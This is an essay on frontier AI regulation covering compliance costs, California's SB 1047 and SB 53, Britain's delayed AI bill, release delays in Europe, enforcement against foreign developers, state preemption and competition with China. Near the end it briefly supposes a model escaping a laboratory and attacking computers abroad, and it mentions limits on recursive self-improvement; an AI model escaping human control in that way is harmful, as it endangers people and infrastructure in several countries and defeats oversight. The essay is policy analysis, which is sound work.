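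A statute that applied the same waiting period to all frontier developers would set each of them back less, though not if close competitors fell below its threshold or outside its territory. It could also cap the wait, as OpenAI's plan would by giving CAISI a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI would then need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Under a compromise, testers could extend the deadline only if they told the developer in writing what they had found and how much longer they needed, and they could not cite a staff shortage as the reason.

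### Lessons from apps and medical devices

Nobody can yet measure how many AI developers a binding regime would deter, so the best evidence on this effect comes from other fields. The most worrying study is of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They also modelled the market with and without the law, and estimated that it reduced long-run consumer surplus (what the apps are worth to users beyond their price) by about a third.

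Some of the lost apps would have succeeded. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will be popular, so a law that discourages thousands of launches also prevents some successful ones. The same summary says that the surviving apps became less intrusive, which was part of the law's purpose. The estimated loss does not include the value of that privacy to users. It also relies heavily on comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes in those years could explain part of the fall.

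We can infer little about frontier developers from the size of this effect. Many apps are made by one or two people, and a few days with a lawyer may cost them more than the app will ever earn, whereas a company with a $500 million model already employs lawyers. The study is more relevant to a law with a low threshold, or one whose duties reach the thousands of small companies that adapt other people's models. Such a law could well reduce the number of those companies, as the GDPR reduced the number of apps in the app store.

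Medical devices are a closer comparison because their makers need approval before they can sell. The FDA puts devices into three classes. It normally demands clinical evidence for the riskiest, Class III. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that the device is equivalent to one already on sale, and most Class I devices need no review. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares established types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with types whose class did not change.

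Fiedler reports in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* that moving medical devices from Class III to Class II raised patents by 15 a year from a base of 8, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. Newcomers made about 30% of the new devices. Rogers found no increase in severe harm to patients, and a decrease for mature technologies and where makers faced more liability, but Fiedler calls the results on harm mixed and somewhat noisy. In a 2023 summary, Rogers estimated that similar changes for 2,500 other device types could be worth up to $55 billion a year if the pattern held.

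This is good evidence that unnecessary approval rules suppress innovation, especially by smaller companies. It also gives some support to the argument that lawsuits and standards can replace review in advance. But the FDA relaxed its rules for devices that doctors had used for years, and presumably chose types with reassuring records. A frontier model has no such record when it is released. Rogers says in his slides that the case for review in advance is compelling for risky, radically new technologies and less clear for established ones. His results suggest that an AI law should let officials move a type of model into a category with lighter rules once experience has shown it to be safe.

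Advance review can also benefit buyers. In a 2020 study, the economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared European and American regulation of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open. Europe let makers sell a stent after fairly little testing, while the United States required much more. European doctors had more stents to choose from and got them sooner, but they knew less about how well each one worked. Grennan and Town estimated that the American requirements were close to the best balance, and that Europe would have gained from more testing before sale.

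A hospital that buys an AI model is in a similar position to those doctors. It can quickly see whether the model writes good summaries, but not whether it will fail dangerously once in 100,000 cases, so a trusted test could make the hospital more willing to buy. The comparison is imperfect because AI tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe, whereas clinical trials can measure how often a stent fails. Better information for customers also does not help outsiders whom a criminal harms with the model.

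### Whether the largest developers gain

The suspicion that leading developers want rules their rivals cannot afford rests partly on timing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development just when his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

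Whatever the motive, regulation can favour incumbents in several ways. The expensive regime above would cost a company with annual sales of $500 million 4.6% of its revenue, but one with $20 billion only about 0.1%. A fee based on revenue would narrow this gap. A proposed ballot initiative in California, for example, would fund an AI safety commission by charging companies up to 0.5% of their Californian revenue. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. It also warned that companies might move research or investment in response, though it could not say whether they would.

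Large companies can also learn about rules before anyone else. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that in August the White House showed its unpublished framework for reviewing models to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations objected that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. They have a strong case, because a company that knows what reviewers will look for can prepare better than one that has to guess. But this advantage comes from a voluntary programme, and a public statute would remove it.

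Limits on the pace of development could matter more than either. Amodei's outline for legislation includes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If the law capped how capable any model could be, other companies could catch up while the leader waited. But a cap on how fast each company's models could improve would protect whoever was ahead when the law took effect, because a company a year behind could improve no faster than the leader and might never catch up.

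The usual reply to the incumbent-advantage argument is that high thresholds spare newcomers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) confirms that neither California's law nor New York's is aimed at small developers, and New York also exempts universities' academic research. The Commerce Department likewise concluded that its proposed reporting requirements would not significantly affect small businesses, because they would cover only companies with vast computing power. It wrote in the Federal Register that every company above its thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company.

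That reply is much less convincing for mid-sized challengers. A developer with $450 million in revenue has a reason to delay growth if crossing the $500 million line would cost it $23 million. Legislators can weaken that incentive by phasing in duties over a year or two. *Automated Compliance* (2026) also suggests passing some rules now but bringing them into force only when AI can do most of the work of complying. This would suit documents and routine checks, where small companies lack staff. It would be a poor way to time a safety test, because a model might become dangerous before AI could handle the paperwork.

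### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers raise a harder problem because the competition they provide benefits many other companies. A start-up can build on a free model without paying a frontier developer or depending on its terms. If a rule discourages the release of such a model, the start-up loses too, but estimates of compliance costs will not include that loss. Omaar (2024) warned the Commerce Department in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects. The Cato Institute is wary even of the government study of open-source models proposed in the draft Great American AI Act, because it thinks the study could signal a willingness to regulate them.

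A report before training would burden open-weight developers about as much as other developers, but a release gate would burden them much more. When a closed model fails a test, its developer can still sell it to vetted customers with extra safeguards and monitor how they use it. An open-weight developer has none of these options once the weights are public. Testers would also have to fine-tune an open-weight model to find out what users could turn it into, which would make testing longer and more expensive.

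Yet checking a model before release is more valuable when its weights will be public, because they can't be recalled. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that causes $100 million of harm a month, and its developer discovers this after two months. If the model is closed, the developer withdraws it and the harm stops at $200 million. If the weights are public, the harm might continue for two years until defenders adapt, for a total of $2.4 billion. Stopping the open-weight release would have prevented 12 times as much harm as stopping the closed one.

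Release restrictions can be narrower for open-weight models than for closed ones. Blocking a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available to download, so officials could restrict only models that would add substantially to what criminals can already get. For those models, the law could require the developer to offer access through its own computers for a few months before publishing the weights. The developer would lose some time and have to pay for hosting, but this would cost it much less than a ban. People would discover many of the model's dangers while it could still be withdrawn, though not all of them, because users cannot fine-tune a hosted model as freely as they could with the weights.

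### The fight over SB 1047

All these arguments arose in California in 2024 over Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down the copies it controlled. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer would have judged that risk itself, without needing state approval, but the attorney general could have sued if its judgement was badly wrong. As CSIS notes, the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

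OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Representative Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Critics feared that it would drive AI companies out of California and penalise developers for what other people did with their models. Supporters of open weights felt the second fear most strongly. If someone spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, the original developer kept its duties towards the modified version, even if it never learned that the version existed. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and after it was amended, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

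The direct cost of compliance is too small to explain such fierce opposition. The Future Society puts it at about $1.4 million for a 10<sup>26</sup> model, which is 1.4% of the bill's $100 million threshold. Even ten times that would be 14%. The risk of being sued over someone else's misuse was harder to estimate and probably mattered more, at least to open-weight developers.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He warned that it could give the public a false sense of security and argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that it ignored where and how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on stronger evidence, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

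Newsom's point about small models is hard to reconcile with the industry's complaint about costs, because covering those models would have extended the law to many more companies with much less money. His point about use is a good reason to regulate an AI system that screens job applicants differently from one that writes poems. It is less persuasive for a model that could help build a weapon, since the danger comes from what a criminal might do with the model, whatever purpose its developer sells it for. His call for evidence was his strongest argument in 2024, before the incidents of 2026 led him to revive parts of the bill.

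Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on advice from the experts Newsom convened after the veto, according to the California State Assembly. An Assembly committee's version of SB 53 would have brought back annual outside audits but delayed them until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The legislature dropped the audits before Newsom signed the bill.

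## Whether one country or state can act alone

Critics of SB 1047 warned that AI companies would leave California. British ministers worry instead that a strict law might lead frontier developers, almost all of which are foreign, to stop selling their newest models in Britain.

### Britain's missing AI bill

After Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an independent public body. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expected the government to publish the bill within weeks. Ministers delayed it, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration, and then talked about a broader one. Keir Starmer's government had introduced neither bill when Andy Burnham replaced him as prime minister.

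The question came up again in September, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, mainly to deal with discrimination, privacy and people's lack of redress. In a letter that month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), made no commitment, saying the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

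The government changed its position slightly on 12 October, when Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said ministers would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services.

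A week later the government tabled its new clause. The clause is meant to help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, with the details left to secondary legislation and consultation. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it could reach a company in California or Beijing, because a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its AI model, even if the customer only built on open weights. Officials could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith also objects that ministers added these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to debate them. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification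 rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as proposed legislation four days later.

This clause is much narrower than the manifesto promise. It covers a model based on who uses it, regardless of what it can do, so officials might have no power over a dangerous new model until an essential service adopted it.

### The committee's report and the minister's refusal

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. Its report of 18 November made recommendations on each of the ten gaps it found in Britain's arrangements. The gaps that matter most for frontier developers concern three stages:

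- during training, developers face too few controls on how they contain a model and use it internally;
- before release, AISI has no legal right of access to a model, and developers need not provide evidence of safety or have anyone verify it;
- at release, nobody in government can stop a dangerous model, and the safeguards for open weights are too weak.

The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee a company will act when its assessment differs from the government's. It proposed combining targeted rules with a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also wanted government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

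On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the central demand, a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. According to Constantin, his main reason was that Britain might lose the newest models if it passed such a law.

*UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports the comment that dealing with these risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. Reynolds said no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having players with no rules. That same week, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law.

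Reynolds's position is in tension with his own government's clause, because a foreign developer that disliked inspections could stop supplying British energy companies, which is the kind of loss he fears. Ministers apparently accept that risk for essential services but not for the whole market.

### How often regulation has cost Europeans access

The best evidence on Reynolds's claim is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across both markets to regulation. Reynolds is therefore right that companies sometimes respond to a law by keeping a product out of the market.

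The main cause, however, was data protection law, especially uncertainty over training models on personal data. The same was true in the well-known cases, except that Apple blamed a competition law.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI suspended it in Italy for about four weeks | The Italian privacy regulator objected to its handling of personal data and lack of age checks |
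| Google's Bard, 2023 | Arrived nearly four months after its American and British launch | The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI, 2024–25 | Meta paused its launch for about nine months | The Irish regulator asked Meta not to train on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024–25 | Reached iPhones about five months late | Apple said competition rules might force it to weaken privacy and security |
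| Llama 3.2 vision models, 2024 | Meta did not license them to people or companies based in the EU | Meta had called Europe's regulation "unpredictable" |

None of these companies was avoiding a safety test. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delay, and *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the same result. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of GovAI's study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study therefore can't show how companies will respond to heavy fines or a demand to withdraw a model.

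The percentages also overstate how much most of the delays mattered. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest, but European software companies could build on it from the first day. Meta, whose models were rarely the best available, had the highest rate of delayed or withheld releases, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

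Although Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, GovAI attributes the gap between Britain and the EU to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applied to language models. A British testing law with clear requirements and a firm deadline would probably cause fewer delays than a vague one with equally demanding tests.

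### The threat to access from Washington

GovAI found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld from Europe in the first five months of 2026. Then the US order against Fable 5 led Anthropic to withdraw that model and the restricted version of Mythos. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

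AISI's early access was just as fragile. In September the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

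Britain had passed no AI law when either of these things happened, so restraint did not protect its access. Ministers could still reasonably conclude that a new law would make matters worse. Constantin writes that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warned that the Trump administration might treat foreign rules for American models as overreach. A British right of access would help against a company that was free to cooperate and chose not to, but it would be of little use if the US government forbade the company to comply.

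### How much leverage a market gives

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether companies would accept those terms depends on what they would lose by leaving.

Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of $40 billion a year, makes 3% of them in Britain and keeps half of that as profit. Leaving Britain would cost it $600 million a year. The expensive testing regime priced earlier cost a leading developer $23 million per model, or $69 million a year for three models, so the company would stay. If Britain held each model back for four weeks, the developer would lose only the British share of the $200 million that a worldwide delay costs, or about $6 million.

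But if a British rule delayed releases everywhere, three delays would cost the company $600 million a year, as much as the British market is worth to it. On these figures, Britain has enough leverage to demand tests for models sold in Britain but not to control when a company trains a model or releases it elsewhere.

A developer's easiest response to a British release gate would therefore be to launch everywhere else first. British companies would wait a month for the model, while a criminal abroad could use it against them from the first day. This is a better argument against a national gate than the fear that developers will leave. It is weaker against mandatory testing without a veto, which need not delay the release and could give British banks advance warning.

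Companies don't always behave as this calculation predicts. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on its Canadian services. News earned Meta little, and paying would have encouraged other countries to ask for the same. A frontier developer might also give up some British revenue to discourage other countries from copying Britain's rules, but withdrawing its main product would be much harder than blocking news was for Meta.

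A larger market has more leverage. The EU's economy is about five times the size of Britain's, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* considers companies more likely to adopt European rules worldwide (the "Brussels Effect") than British ones. It recommends that Britain align its approach with existing international commitments and the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. If one set of tests satisfied both Britain and the EU, complying with British rules would cost companies less, and they would have less reason to leave. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a future in which even open-source developers adopt more or less responsible release practices to protect their reputations and keep access to Europe's market.

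### What a country can enforce against a foreign developer

International law generally allows a country to regulate conduct abroad that has serious effects at home, but the country's inspectors may not enter a foreign data centre without the host government's consent. The EU's AI Act works within this limit. It applies to developers anywhere once they put a model on the EU market, and requires those based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU.

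| Stage | What a country can demand | How it can enforce the demand | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training abroad | A report before training, as a condition of later sale | Refuse the sale or fine a local subsidiary | It can't stop the run, and has no hold over a company that never sells there |
| Internal use abroad | Incident reports, on the same condition | As above | Officials may never learn of an incident that the company hides |
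| Sale at home | Tests, fixes or withdrawal | Fines, and orders to app stores, cloud companies and customers | Some users will disguise their location |
| Open-weight download | Tests before local businesses host or use the model | Orders to those businesses | Private copies survive |

Training abroad is the hardest stage to control, so a report before training works best as a condition of later sale. A developer that wanted to sell in Britain next year would have to file on time this year. Britain could require the report without assessing the training run, and would already have the developer's plan if something went wrong. Britain also has more power over Google DeepMind, a leading developer, than Reynolds's remark suggests, because the company has its headquarters in London. A British court could summon its managers and demand its records, though its American parent could move sensitive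 work elsewhere.

A government often cannot enforce its rules on foreign developers of open-weight models. The Commons committee notes that Chinese companies increasingly release such models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of how far one laboratory's restraint delays others, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. A foreign government therefore had 11 days to test the hosted version and warn people before the model could no longer be recalled.

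Kimi K3's size still leaves a government some control. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, or 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few criminals own that much hardware, so many would have to rent it from cloud companies, which a government can regulate. Regulating cloud companies does not work for small models distilled from a large one, such as the six that DeepSeek released with its R1 model in 2025, because some of those run on an ordinary computer.

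The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's clause would similarly work through the companies that adopt a model. Britain might struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no British assets, but it could probably tell a power station's operator to stop using the developer's model.

A country can get some protection without any power over developers. The University of Surrey describes a paper arguing that, for a country with limited resources, a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure currently buys more protection than one spent on training an advanced model. Better passwords and prompt software updates also work against models that Britain cannot regulate. They would help less against an attack that uses a new technique, as the Astra models did in AISI's tests.

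### American states and preemption

California is better placed than Britain to act alone because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The state can examine their records, question their staff and regulate their internal use of models directly. To escape regulation, a company would have to move its researchers out of California and stop doing business there, since the state could still regulate what it sold there.

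But Congress can preempt California's laws. It can specify which state laws it is replacing, or courts can infer preemption when a company can't obey both the state and federal law or when the state law obstructs the federal one. A president can't preempt state laws by executive order. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states, but California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

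CSIS reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears a chilling effect on development. Congress has been less willing to block state regulation. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the newsletter AI Central. The draft Great American AI Act proposes a milder three-year freeze on state regulation in return for federal duties.

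Supporters of a single national rule have three main arguments. Companies would not have to follow 50 different laws. Californian legislators would not set policy for Texans, who cannot vote them out. And federal agencies hold the classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that serious testing requires.

The first argument is weak for disclosure laws and strong for release gates. California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical transparency rules, and a company can satisfy different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. But if ten states each required models to pass an independent test before release, and each test wrongly failed 5% of harmless models, about 40% of harmless models would fail at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). One cautious state could delay a release for the whole country, because developers can't easily keep a model out of a single state.

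The case for treating federal law as a minimum is that Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, while three states have, and that states can correct a weak federal rule or fill a gap Congress did not foresee. Federal health privacy law already lets states protect patients more strictly. Overriding stricter state laws can weaken protection. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state laws against predatory lending without putting equally strict rules in their place. Four years later, bad mortgages helped to cause a financial crisis, though economists dispute how much the exemption contributed.

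A freeze on state AI laws could leave a gap in oversight if it started before the federal duties did. If the freeze in the draft Great American AI Act began immediately, developers would be subject to neither the suspended state laws nor outside audits for a year, until the audits started. Most of the federal duties would also lapse after three years, when states might have no regulators ready to take over.

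Congress could avoid both problems by preempting each type of state rule only when an equivalent federal duty takes effect. A working federal check before release would replace the state checks. States could keep their whistleblower protections, lawsuits and incident-reporting rules, because these don't delay a release.

### The argument from China

Opponents of binding duties often say that any delay helps China. The argument holds only if American companies would slow down, Chinese companies would not, and the difference would matter.

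How much a delay matters depends on whether it accumulates. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind. If a rule makes every American developer wait one month before each launch, customers get each model a month late, but researchers can go on training the next one. The lead in available models falls to five months and stays there. A limit that slowed American development by 10% would matter far more, because it would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against limits on development but a weak one against short tests before release, as long as testing doesn't tie up the staff and chips needed for the next model.

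A rule that forces careless developers to guard their models' weights could improve safety and even protect the American lead, because a Chinese company that steals a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it.

China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer many generative AI services to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard calls for testing at least 1,000 answers, of which 90% must be acceptable. The tests cover discrimination, privacy and content that threatens the Communist Party's control, but they do little to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The rules do not cover research or services offered only abroad. They are a poor model for frontier safety law, but they show that China does regulate its developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot became strong competitors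 while these pre-release checks were in force.

The United States can also slow Chinese developers without slowing its own. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. A new American rule requires licences for advanced chips in many of those centres. If the controls work, American developers can spend a few weeks on testing with less risk of falling behind. But the controls may give China less reason to cooperate.

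The US and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were. The Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such promise in any written statement.

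These talks have not required anyone to test a model or report a training run. They are evidence that China will discuss the risks, but not that it would accept inspections. A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful soon, because a model that escapes from a laboratory in one country may attack computers in the other, and officials there would need to know quickly that it was an accident.

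Other countries have not waited for the United States and China to agree. On 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore among them. The signatories also suggested a new international body to set standards, check compliance and bring governments together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

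The statement is not binding, but a group of that size could solve part of the problem Reynolds describes. A developer might give up the British market to avoid a test, but it would be much less willing to give up Germany, Canada and Australia as well. If the members accepted one another's test results, a developer would have to pass only once. The members would still have little power over training in the US or China, and the US government could retaliate against the whole group.

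Britain could join or lead such an effort when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year. Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement, and the Commons committee is gathering evidence on a convention for 2027. On 29 November AISI wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The next day, according to Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister read the letter to MPs and called for "a new conversation about AI". Six days later, Reynolds ruled out a testing law in Britain. If Britain asks other governments to make testing compulsory, they can reasonably ask why it has not done so itself.
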